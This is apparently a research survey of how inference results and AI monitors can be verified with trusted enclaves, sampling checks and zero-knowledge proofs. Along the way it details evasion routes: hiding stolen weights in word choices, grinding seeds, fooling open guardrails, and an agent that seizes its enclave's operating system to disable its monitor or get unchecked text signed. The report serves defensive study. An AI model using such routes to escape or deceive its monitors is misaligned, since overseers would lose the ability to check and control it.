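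The checks also have to avoid false alarms. None occurred in 1,000 honest runs of each check, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer from a 32-layer model, which involves 64,000 checks, would produce almost 200 false alarms. An auditor would need far longer tests before treating a failed check as evidence of cheating. If the operator's GPU performs the calibration runs, it can return deliberately noisy results to widen the tolerance, which is a reason to calibrate on a machine the auditor controls.

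In the exponential check, the enclave multiplies the residual by a random number from a bell curve before comparing it with the tolerance. This multiplication looks like a mistake, because the enclave already has the residual and could compare it directly. A random number near zero can let a large residual pass. Repeating the comparison makes that unlikely, but the random factor doesn't appear to add any protection.

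Exact arithmetic would remove the tolerance, but it would also change the model. Batan Arachchige and colleagues adapted Slalom's whole-number arithmetic to the 3-billion-weight Llama model but left out Slalom's checks. None of the 100 answers matched the original model's exactly, and only 20% of the tokens did. Much of the mismatch comes from early differences that carry through the rest of an answer, and similarity in meaning was still 93%. VeriAttn still has part of this problem, because Chen and colleagues suggest using the older split, with its whole-number checks, for the layers outside attention.

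### Other enclave designs for transformers

Most recent systems that pair a CPU enclave with an untrusted GPU aim to keep prompts or weights secret. *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEEs and Crypto-protected Accelerators* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes TwinShield, the one closest to VeriAttn. TwinShield also moves attention and softmax to the GPU, and it disguises both the data and the model. It runs about 87% of the computation on the GPU and was 4.0 to 6.1 times faster than earlier approaches.

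According to Batan Arachchige and colleagues, TwinShield also verifies the GPU's results. They criticise its method of disguising data for the non-linear steps, which combines scaling with shuffling and has no security proof. An auditor who only wants to know whether the computation was correct could omit the disguise. VeriAttn does not disguise its data. Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem to add a disguise without losing the speed, because existing methods recover the result of a single matrix product, whereas VeriAttn's GPU performs a chain of different operations.

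An enclave can also check results with less computation by hiding test inputs among the real ones. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes how two systems, SOTER and TSQP, do this. The enclave stores a fixed set of inputs with their correct outputs and mixes the inputs in random proportions to make each new test input. Because the layer is linear, mixing the stored outputs in the same proportions gives the correct answer with almost no computation. But the check covers only the test inputs, so an operator who can recognise them can process them correctly and cheat on the rest. Freivalds' test doesn't have this weakness because it checks the actual result.

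### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

Chen and colleagues also compared VeriAttn with zkLLM, a 2024 system by Sun, Li and Zhang that uses no trusted hardware. In zkLLM, the operator publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that ties the operator to one set of weights. With each answer, the operator provides a proof that those weights produced it. The proof is called "zero-knowledge" because anyone can check it without seeing the weights.

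On the 8-billion-weight Llama model, generating proofs took about 100 times as long as running VeriAttn, both for the first token and for each later one. An operator could deliver the answer first and the proof later, but would still have to pay for the computation.

In return, the relying party no longer has to trust a processor manufacturer, the code in an enclave or the secrecy of any stored random numbers. An operator who opens up the processor and reads its memory can defeat VeriAttn, but that access doesn't help them forge a proof. The chance of a false proof passing is negligible, and the check allows no tolerance within which an operator could hide an error. Anyone who receives the proof later, such as a court or a second regulator, can also use it as valid evidence.

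The guarantee covers the model as the proof system encodes it. This encoding usually uses whole-number arithmetic, which again means changing the model. In 2025, *TAO* judged it impractical to prove the computations of large models in their normal floating-point form.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the computation needed by proving only a sample of a model's layers, and covers models from GPT-2 to one with 70 billion weights. It also explains why a commitment can't simply replace the enclave in the checks that need less computation. Freivalds' test needs the weights themselves, so an auditor who holds only their fingerprint can't run it. An enclave can hold the weights and run the test for the auditor without revealing the weights to anyone.

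## Can a trusted checker examine only a sample?

An enclave that checks every layer slows down every answer, because the server has to wait for the checks. An auditor can instead let the server answer at full speed and have a trusted machine repeat a random fraction of the work afterwards. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes such a system.

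### Commit, select, re-run, compare

To commit to what it did, the server first records the prompt, the answer, the model version and the random seed used to choose tokens for each request. It hashes every record, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left, the root of a Merkle tree. The enclave stores this 32-byte root. After that, the operator can't alter a record without changing the root. To show that a record belongs to a tree of a million, the server sends the record and 20 hashes (640 bytes).

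The enclave draws random numbers to select records only after it has the root. An operator who could predict the selection could cheat on the other records. If the host fails to produce a selected record, the enclave should count that as a failed check. Otherwise, the operator could claim to have lost any record that would reveal cheating.

The checker then runs the model on the prompt and the recorded answer together, as one prefill, instead of generating the answer again. This gives it the model's scores for the next token at every position. Rinberg and colleagues put prefill throughput at 3 to 10 times that of decoding. The CPU from the earlier example needs at least 52 milliseconds to read an 8-billion-weight model once, so writing a 500-token answer, which requires reading the weights for each token, takes at least 26 seconds. To check the answer, the CPU can read the weights once for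 all the tokens, so the speed of the check is limited by arithmetic instead.

Finally, the checker compares the recorded tokens with the ones its own copy of the model would have chosen, allowing for rounding.

Since nobody is waiting for the verdict, the checker can collect hundreds of records into one batch or run on a slower machine. Sampling also means that little data has to enter the enclave. For the server described earlier, which generates 5,000 tokens a second, a 1% sample is 200 bytes a second plus the prompts.

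### What a random sample catches

If the checker selects each output with probability q, and the operator has altered n outputs, the chance of selecting at least one altered output is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With 1% of outputs checked and 300 altered, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With a single altered output it is 1%.

| Share of outputs checked | 1 altered | 30 altered | 300 altered | 3,000 altered |
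|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 10% | 96% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The number of messages a checker needs to sample doesn't depend on how many the server sends. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of messages are bad, 460 random samples include at least one bad message with 99% confidence. Including at least 100 bad messages with the same confidence takes 12,460 samples, which is 0.0025% of a day's traffic if the server sends 1 TB of text a day at 2 KB per message.

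The formula assumes that the checker recognises every altered output it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the 95% falls to 78%.

Sampling works best against cheating that is worthwhile only when repeated. If an operator saves one cent per answer by using a cheaper model, and the checker examines 1% of answers, a fine of more than about a dollar for each detected answer makes the scheme lose money on average. Stealing a large model's weights also takes many messages, so the checker has many chances to catch it.

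Checking a sample can't undo a harm that needs only one output, such as instructions for a weapon, a leaked password or an agent's command to delete files. If the checker examines 1% of outputs, an operator can send an average of 99 altered outputs before the first one is selected. A fast attack can also finish before anyone reads the alert, for example if 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues mention holding traffic until it passes the check, but the checker would have to examine every answer to stop harms that need only one.

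### Telling rounding errors from tampering

An honest re-run often gives a different answer because of rounding, even on the same GPU if it is serving a different number of requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which one large model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers. Once one token differs, everything after it may differ too, which is another reason to feed the checker the recorded answer.

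The first method, Token-DiFR, uses the sampling seed. The serving program vLLM chooses a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. A checker with the seed can reproduce these random numbers. Suppose the checker's totals are 7.31 for "river", 7.30 for "stream" and 4.10 for "bank". Rounding could explain why the server recorded "stream", which is 0.01 below the highest total, but not "bank", which is 3.21 below. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with gaps from honest runs on trusted hardware.

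Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. An honest server's tokens matched the checker's exactly over 98% of the time. The method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the advertised 16-bit version almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A less precise key-value cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because a slightly altered system still produces the same token over 95% of the time. A short answer from such a system could therefore pass even if the checker selected it.

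Differences in hardware also make it harder to detect small changes, such as a 10% increase in temperature (the setting that controls how varied the text is). For the 30-billion-weight model, the standard score could reliably detect that increase when the checker used the same hardware and software as the server, but not when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs.

Without the seed, a checker can only measure how probable the text is under the model. Detecting some kinds of cheating this way takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples as checking with the seed, and an operator can defeat the check by adjusting the temperature until the average probability looks right. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the checker doesn't need the seed. But an operator could then run the model it claims to run for temperature-zero requests and one that needs less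 compute for all other requests.

### Limiting what a compromised server can leak

Rinberg and colleagues, who include several of the DiFR researchers, apply the seed method to weight theft. The attacker they consider controls the inference server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, for example by writing "begin" for a 0 and "start" for a 1. The checker verifies that the claimed model could have chosen each token with the recorded seed.

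For each token, the checker estimates the probability that the sampling seed would have produced it, given a realistic amount of rounding noise, and flags the token if the estimate is below a threshold. An attacker can avoid being flagged only by choosing tokens above the threshold. A choice between two such tokens carries one bit, and a position with only one carries no information. In the experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one token above the threshold, so a 500-token answer with two options at each of those positions could carry about 10 bits. An attacker with a free choice of every token could send about 16 bits per token, or 8,000 in all.

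The noise estimate is imperfect. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens got the worst possible score. The researchers therefore also considered how highly the model ranked each token. A low-scoring token among the model's top eight choices counts as "suspicious" and can carry at most 3 bits, while one outside the top eight counts as "dangerous".

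The tests covered four models, with 500 prompts and up to 500 tokens per answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the combined method limited the leak to under 0.5% of what an unchecked attacker could send. At 1 TB of text per day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues calculated this limit by counting acceptable tokens in honest traffic. They did not simulate an attacker, and they acknowledge that one might find prompts that give the model more close choices between tokens.

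The paper gives two false-positive rates, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. At 1% of tokens, an honest 500-token answer would trigger five false alarms on average, while at 0.01% only about one answer in 20 would trigger any. The graphs use percentages, which suggests that the lower figure is intended.

All of this assumes a trusted verification server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it in a GPU's TEE or on plain CPUs. CPUs are inefficient for this, but the checker can be much slower than the main service. The server could also be almost entirely cut off from the network, or independent teams could run several servers. The experiments tested the scoring but did not use an enclave.

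The system also needs a complete and accurate log, because answers or whole workloads that the host never declares can't enter the sample. The attacker must not control the seeds. An attacker who tried 1,024 seeds for an answer and kept the most useful result could send 10 bits without choosing any improbable tokens. An enclave could prevent this by generating the seeds itself and allowing only one per request.

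### Activation fingerprints

A checker can learn little about the computation from the tokens alone, so some methods also have the server record part of its activations. In Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues' *TOPLOC* (2025), the server takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. The server encodes the values and their positions as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the full activations of those 32 tokens.

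The checker recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its scale. It also compares the finer digits. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software had at most 28 mismatches, below the threshold of 38. Changing the prompt caused at least 67 mismatches, even when the change was a short instruction to praise tacos, and using a different model caused at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic and expect subtle prompt changes to be much harder to detect.

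Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses each activation into a few numbers using a random matrix known to both sides. It detected 4-bit weights after two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

| Method | What the server records besides the text | What the checker must hold | Tokens needed to detect 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Seed | Weights, full prompt, seed, sampling code | About 300 |
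| Activation-DiFR | Compressed activations | Weights, full prompt, compression matrix | 2 |
| TOPLOC | 128 large activation values per 32 tokens | Weights, full prompt | A few, with a trained classifier in the DiFR tests |

A fingerprint shows that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. An operator can write an answer with a small model, run the large one over it once and record a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the operator has no financial motive to do this, because the correct model still has to be run. But prefill is several times cheaper than decoding, so the operator would still save some money. The seed check matters more than the fingerprint when monitoring depends on where a text came from, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both for critical work.

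*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in use. The project trained a language model on computers belonging to many contributors, whom the organisers didn't have to trust. Its checkers could audit work up to 100 times faster than contributors produced it. The project rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones, and contributors couldn't predict which batches it would sample.

A checker can also sample within one computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all of a model's intermediate values, then reveals only those along a path through the network and the weights involved. On a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof. The method is faster because it relies on measured differences between computations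 instead of cryptographic assumptions.

### Clients of closed models

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a customer of a closed model can't use re-execution. The customer doesn't have the weights, can't see the hidden instructions the company adds to each prompt, and usually doesn't know the seed. A TEE could hold all of these, but Song argues that the customer would then have to trust the chip vendor's keys, firmware and resistance to leaks. It also ties the service to particular confidential GPUs and excludes other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

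Sampling depends less on particular chips than confidential inference does, because only the checker needs a TEE. A company could serve its model on other chips and re-run the sample on a confidential GPU. The customer would see only the verdict and a hash of the weights. However, rounding differences between the chips might hide small changes, and the DiFR tests used only NVIDIA GPUs. The customer would also still have to trust the enclave's vendor.

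Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that trust. Song calls FlashProve the most efficient such system he knows of, and reports that proving a computation with it on one GPU takes 71 to 93 times as long as prefill on a server with eight H100s. According to *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds per active weight per token on an H100 with 24 CPU cores, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM on an older GPU. At FlashProve's rate, proving 1,000 tokens from a model with 8 billion active weights would take about 4.5 seconds. Like most such systems, FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model.

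FlashProve-Next combines proofs with sampling. The company running the model publishes one commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and serves the model in normal floating point. After each answer, it commits to a record of the computation. A hash of this second commitment selects random blocks, and the company proves in zero knowledge that each block is correct to within rounding error. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary CPU.

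Because the company computes the selection itself, it could keep making new commitments until one produced a favourable selection. Song therefore assumes it may make 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the errors is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ for a single attempt, and about 1 in 2⁴¹ across all 2⁶⁴ attempts. The standard setting draws 105 samples from each of three pools.

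At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Reducing this limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song chose the default to catch large savings, such as a switch to a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to an answer, so the check would give an auditor little protection against a single altered sentence.

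The system is also at an early stage. Song, an independent researcher, reports that a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time, with fewer samples and a weaker guarantee. The argument that this version reveals nothing about the weights is incomplete.

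## What have guardrails and policy monitors in enclaves achieved?

A checker can establish that a certain model produced a text, but judging whether the text is harmful requires a monitor. Three systems from 2026 put monitors in enclaves, each to give assurance to a different group. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is meant to let users of an AI agent confirm that its developer runs the advertised safety filter. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) is meant to let regulators confirm that an agent kept to a policy during a trial. The protocol in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) is meant to let an AI company's customers confirm that the company searches their conversations only for agreed purposes.

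| System | Inside the enclave | Outside the enclave | What the evidence proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The agent program and the code that calls the guardrail | The main language model, the safety classifier and web services | The published wrapper code was running and signed this answer |
| KNOX | The agent's models, the monitor and the judge model | The remote services behind the agent's tools | Nobody has altered the monitor's record of the run |
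| Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring | An open classifier and the code that enforces the agreed scope | The company's chat service and the stored logs | The enclave's code runs only plans that both parties signed |

### From a question to a signed document

Proof-of-Guardrail addresses the risk that an agent's developer is dishonest or careless. For example, a company might advertise an AI financial adviser whose answers are fact-checked, then switch off the fact-checker and tell the agent to praise the company's own shares. Users couldn't tell, because they see only the answers.

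Jin and colleagues put OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs tools and replies to messages, in an AWS Nitro enclave. The enclave is a separate virtual machine on a server that the developer rents from Amazon. Amazon's hypervisor isolates and measures the enclave, so the user has to trust Amazon. This setup suits a user who distrusts the agent's developer, but not an auditor who distrusts the cloud provider.

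In the demonstration, someone on the messaging service Telegram asks the agent whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency. The request goes through these steps:

1. Before any request arrives, Nitro measures an image that contains a small Linux system, the guardrail and a wrapper program. The wrapper restricts the enclave's network access and starts the agent. The developer's private instructions enter only after the measurement, so users can verify the guardrail without seeing them.
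2. The agent receives the question. It can reach a language model only through a proxy in the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to the question.
3. The main model, GPT-5.1, drafts an answer. The proxy checks any tool calls and then the answer, which it holds back until the text is complete.
4. A signing service in the enclave hashes the answer and requests a document from Nitro's security module. The document contains the hash, the enclave's measurements, the time and a chain of certificates, all under Amazon's signature.
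5. The user verifies the signature and the measurement, then hashes the answer to see whether it matches the document.

Sahara AI's project web page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describes a hash that covers both the question and the answer. The Telegram version hashes only the answer, so someone could present a genuine "yes, that is safe" as the answer to a different question.

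### Delay, price and tampering tests

Jin and colleagues tested two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Loki. Llama Guard 3 is a classifier with 8 billion weights that labels text as safe or unsafe. Loki is a fact-checking tool that picks out the claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence. The table gives average times.

| Step | With the enclave | Without it | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
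| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Writing the answer in that test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Writing the answer in that test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |
| Producing the signed document | 98 ms | – | – |
| Verifying it on the user's side | 5 ms | – | – |

The slowdown comes from encryption and from the proxies that carry the enclave's network traffic. The percentages are rough because individual times varied a lot. The answers that averaged 2,828 ms had a standard deviation of 1,663 ms. The percentages also don't measure how fast a language model runs in an enclave, because both models ran elsewhere.

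The enclave server cost $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), 18.5 times as much as an ordinary server at $0.0104 an hour (about $8 a month). Most of the difference comes from the size of the server. A Nitro enclave has to keep its whole runtime in memory, including the Linux kernel, software libraries and working space, while the agent alone fits on a very small server. A developer who already rents a larger machine would see a much smaller increase.

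To test for tampering, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer in another 100. Verification failed every time. Hashes and signatures catch such changes by design, so these trials mainly confirm that the software uses them correctly. The researchers did not try to get a harmful answer past the guardrail in any of these trials.

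### A classifier outside the enclave

The enclave in these tests held the wrapper but not the classifier. The wrapper sent each text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a reseller of model access, and it also called GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The signed document therefore proves that the published code was in place to send the text for checking and act on the reply, but not that the service ran Llama Guard 3 rather than a cheaper model. The wrapper can verify the service's certificate, so the developer can't redirect the calls to an impostor. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust the service itself.

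Even the genuine classifier made many mistakes. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations, it caught 54% of unsafe texts, and only 59% of the texts it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.56 out of 1. Loki did better on false claims, with an F1 score of 0.76.

A malicious developer can make these results worse. The guardrail has to be open source, so the developer can test instructions on a private copy until harmful answers pass, and every such answer will come with a valid proof. The researchers therefore warn against advertising proof of execution as proof of safety. They recommend that users insist on guardrails that the research community rates highly, since most users won't evaluate one themselves.

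### Tests before deployment

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a language model inside a Nitro enclave to prove how it had scored on safety tests before release. An auditor may want to keep the test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them, and the company wants to keep its weights secret, so both send their data to the enclave encrypted. The enclave runs the tests, signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

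When the company later offers the model to users, another enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log and does not start if they differ. It can then sign each answer together with the test result, so users know the answer came from the model that was tested.

The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, on four processor cores. It generated 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, compared with 2.04 outside it and 202 on a GPU, so most of the slowdown came from using a CPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of 48. The paper's headline ratio of 21.7 compares the GPU with a CPU outside the enclave. Compression also lowered accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions, from 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the GPU to 51.4%.

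Llama Guard 3 has the same number of weights, so it would probably also run slowly in a Nitro enclave. A developer who wants to run the classifier in a trusted execution environment would do better with a confidential GPU.

An attested test score describes how a model behaved on the test questions, but it gives a user no assurance about any particular answer. A guardrail checks individual answers, though imperfectly. Jin and colleagues also see a practical advantage in guardrails, because a developer can adopt one that others have already tested and avoid running a full audit.

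### How KNOX holds an agent to its plan

The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under supervision before selling them. The Act doesn't specify how a sandbox should work technically, and KNOX proposes a technical design. All its models run in a TDX confidential VM and on an H100 GPU in confidential mode. The attestation evidence includes hashes of the models' weights, so a regulator doesn't have to trust an outside service to run the right classifier.

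Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report and email the summary to an auditor. A planner model lists, in order, the tool calls the job should need. KNOX stores this list in a policy manifest, along with the applicable laws, the system calls (requests to the operating system) that the tools may make, and stopping conditions such as a time limit. The enclave signs the manifest together with the user's request, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy.

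Another model, the executor, then does the work. It reads web pages and emails, which may contain an attacker's instructions, whereas the planner never sees them. The monitor examines each tool call before it takes effect, using four guards:

- The trajectory guard hashes the proposed call and compares it with the hash of the next call on the list. A call with the wrong tool, the wrong details or the wrong position fails.
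- The system-call guard blocks operating-system requests that the planned tools don't need. Linux filters also enforce these limits on the executor, including which files it may open and how many processes it may start.
- The stop guard ends the run when it reaches a limit or someone interrupts it.
- The regulation guard asks a judge model whether a disclosure is lawful under the EU's data-protection law (GDPR) or the US health-privacy law (HIPAA).

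For the regulation guard, the monitor reduces each action to its sender, its recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms of the transfer. For example, a hospital's agent might send a patient's laboratory results to an insurer for payment. If only the recipient changed, to a marketing company, a different legal provision would apply and the judge might have to give a different answer.

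The monitor records every action and verdict in an execution graph, which is a form of hash-chained log:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the chain's hash after entry i, H is the hash function, seqᵢ is the entry's number, mᵢ is a hash of its contents, and ‖ means concatenation. Anyone who deletes, reorders or edits an entry changes the final hash. If several agents share a job, a separate hash records how the work branched. The hardware signs both hashes once, at the end of the run. Any number of regulators can check the same file independently.

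If the host kills the virtual machine during a run, the record in memory disappears. A company could use this to discard an embarrassing run and start again, so a regulator would also need to know how many runs took place.

### What the KNOX tests found

Duddu and colleagues built 400 test cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks that covers 40 services such as Gmail and Slack. The tools were simulated and returned placeholder replies. The researchers tried three executor models and several arrangements of tasks and agents.

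The trajectory guard blocked every call that departed from the plan and allowed every call that matched it, as an exact comparison should. This doesn't show that an agent could finish real work under the guard. The planner writes its list before anyone has read the report, so the list can't include the text of the summary. In the example manifest, the email entry lists only the recipient. If the guard doesn't check the text, injected instructions could change the email's content, but if the text has to match, the guard would block an honest agent. The researchers accept that KNOX will block some harmless actions, and suggest that regulators use the share of blocked actions as evidence about an agent. That may be reasonable in a trial, but a commercial service would probably lose too many tasks, as the strictest version of KAIROS did.

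The judge, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, was less reliable than the exact guards.

| Executor model | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma as the executor, almost one in five unlawful disclosures got through, which contradicts the paper's summary that the monitor prevents any deviation. The percentages come from a small number of cases, because the set contained 75 lawful and 75 unlawful cases and the researchers scored only those in which the executor sent protected data.

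The monitor also can't observe system calls that a tool makes while running. In a set of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of forbidden requests. It stopped all the requests that passed through it, but only 48% of those from inside a running tool. With the Linux filters added, KNOX stopped every forbidden request.

The hardware's signature doesn't directly cover these filters, because it covers the virtual machine as it was at launch and KNOX chooses new filters for each request. The regulator has to rely on the measured code to have installed them correctly. Duddu and colleagues propose adding the installed filters to the hardware's runtime measurements, but they haven't done so yet. They also claim that a regulator can confirm offline that the kernel enforced the policy, but that seems to require this addition.

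### What the 1% figure leaves out

KNOX's own bookkeeping took little time. Producing the hardware's signature took about 4 milliseconds. All four guards together added 0.02–0.08% to a single agent's running time and at most 0.42% when several agents worked in parallel. The highest figure for any one guard was 0.7%, which is the basis for the paper's claim of under 1% overhead.

These figures cover only work that needs no language model, such as hashing, comparing and recording, so they exclude running the judge model. Tests with the regulation guard took 29 to 231 seconds, while those with the trajectory guard took 6 to 117 seconds. The tasks also differed, so the judge may not account for the whole gap. Still, an operator would notice a delay of this size far more than a few milliseconds of signing.

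The 1% also excludes the slowdown from running the models in enclaves and a one-time hash of their weights. Duddu and colleagues put that slowdown at under 7%, citing three earlier benchmarks. But one of these, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured much larger throughput losses.

### A scope that both sides sign

AI companies monitor conversations for misuse, such as attempts to build a weapon. Changing one sentence in the monitor's instructions can make it search for political opinions instead, and customers can't see those instructions. Some customers therefore negotiate "zero data retention", under which the company keeps none of their conversations. The company can then check only one message at a time, so it may miss a series of harmless-looking questions that are dangerous together.

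In Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring, the company and the customer both sign a plan specifying what the monitor may look for. An open-source language model in an attested enclave carries out the plan and never evaluates a question outside it. Both parties must sign again to change the scope.

A related blog post, *Auditor-in-a-Box*, describes how this could work with stored conversations:

1. The two parties sign a plan that lists the permitted kinds of question and the form of the output.
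2. The enclave creates a key pair and publishes the public key with its attestation. Only the same program on the same chip can recover the private key after a restart.
3. The company encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the encrypted copy.
4. When the company wants to check for misuse, it sends the enclave the plan, the encrypted logs and its question. The enclave compares the question with the plan, runs it if it conforms, and releases only the agreed output.

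The output could be as little as one bit, such as yes or no. Ordinary code can enforce this limit, so even an attacker who completely fooled the language model would extract only one bit per run. A thousand runs could reveal a thousand bits, so the plan should also limit how often the company may ask.

The scope check gives a weaker guarantee. Comparing a plain-English question with a written policy takes judgement, so this design uses a language model to do it. The attestation proves that the agreed model made the decision, but the decision may still be wrong.

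The same team built a prototype in a rented confidential VM. In its example, a user uploads her chats and the company may ask only what share of them concern work. The enclave removes personal details, withholds results about fewer than three conversations and releases only the totals. The prototype ran its example plans from start to finish, but it isn't ready for private data. Anyone can log in as either party and read what the other submitted, a restart may erase everything, and nobody has seriously tried to break it. The post has no figures for how often the classifier misses misuse or approves a question outside the scope.

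### Fooling the model, or feeding it false data

Because the model is open, either party can practise on a copy until they find text that reliably misleads the model. *Auditor-in-a-Box* suggests approving several models and letting the enclave pick one at random for each run, so that an attack has to work on all of them. Each party could also add a secret filter that looks for manipulation. The other party can't inspect that filter, so the filter should be able to read the data but output only a few bits.

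The accused party can appeal a false alarm by correcting the data that triggered it or proposing another question whose answer would clear it. The enclave evaluates the appeal using prompts that both parties have signed. A public log records each attempt, which would expose someone who kept trying small changes until one worked. The post argues that a good appeals process allows a more sensitive classifier, because false alarms then do less damage.

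A reader of *Auditor-in-a-Box* on the forum LessWrong proposed using closed models instead, such as five models, each from an auditor in a different country, deciding by majority vote. The reader also objected to letting each party submit its own data, because the party could too easily alter it beforehand, and suggested that the enclave query the data centre directly.

The objection about data also applies to monitoring stored conversations. The company encrypts the logs itself, so it can omit or change some of them. Unless it also runs its chat service in an enclave, it sees each conversation in readable form while answering and could keep another copy. The post acknowledges part of this problem by distinguishing proof that an agreed check took place from proof that nothing else did. To establish that nothing else took place, it relies on human auditors who regularly visit and look through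 the company's systems. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) also proposes using TEEs to audit private data that its owner won't show to the auditor.

### Can the agent share the monitor's enclave?

Proof-of-Guardrail and KNOX both put the agent in the same enclave as its monitor. This helps with complete mediation, because measured code controls the agent's routes to the outside. But the hardware protects an enclave from the host and doesn't protect programs in the same virtual machine from each other. If the agent took control of the guest operating system, it could switch off the monitor without changing the launch measurement.

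The signing service is a particular weakness in Proof-of-Guardrail. The agent requests a signature by sending its answer to a service in the enclave. That answer should already have passed the guardrail, because the agent got it from the model through the proxy. But an agent that can run commands might write a script that assembles different text and sends it for signing. The user would then receive a valid document for text that never went through the guardrail.

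Jin and colleagues recommend letting developers add prompts, but not executable code, to the enclave after it is measured. All the code in the enclave would then be public and measured, and reviewers could check it for ways around the guardrail. A developer with private tools would have to publish them or run them elsewhere. The rule doesn't cover code the model writes while working, so the wrapper would have to block that code from running or confine it.

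KNOX confines its executor with the Linux filters, which by default prevent it from interfering with other processes. The planner, the executor, the monitor and the key that signs the records still share one virtual machine. An attacker who got past the filters through a flaw in the Linux kernel could steal the key and sign a false record. Duddu and colleagues assume that the models come from trustworthy sources and that attackers control only the content the agent reads. Following OpenAI's advice to assume that models may attack the control environment would require stronger separation.

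A designer could put the monitor and the agent in separate enclaves, much as KAIROS keeps its agent in a small virtual machine that the monitor watches from outside. The relying party would have to verify two attestations, and messages between the enclaves would need encryption because they would pass through the host. *The Road to Trust* describes SGX-style enclaves that run inside a confidential VM on AMD processors. Such an enclave would keep the monitor and its signing key separate from the agent's operating system. Calls to the monitor would be slower, but this would hardly matter for an agent whose tasks take several seconds.

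## What can the host still do around an intact enclave?

If the hardware works as specified, the operator can't read or alter the monitor. The operator still decides what else runs on the server, what data reaches the monitor, when the monitor gets processor time, and which files it receives after a restart.

### Work that never reaches the monitor

An attestation covers one enclave. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the host can start a second confidential VM with a different model or no monitor. Neither VM can inspect the other, so an auditor could receive valid attestations for every declared workload and still miss some of the computation.

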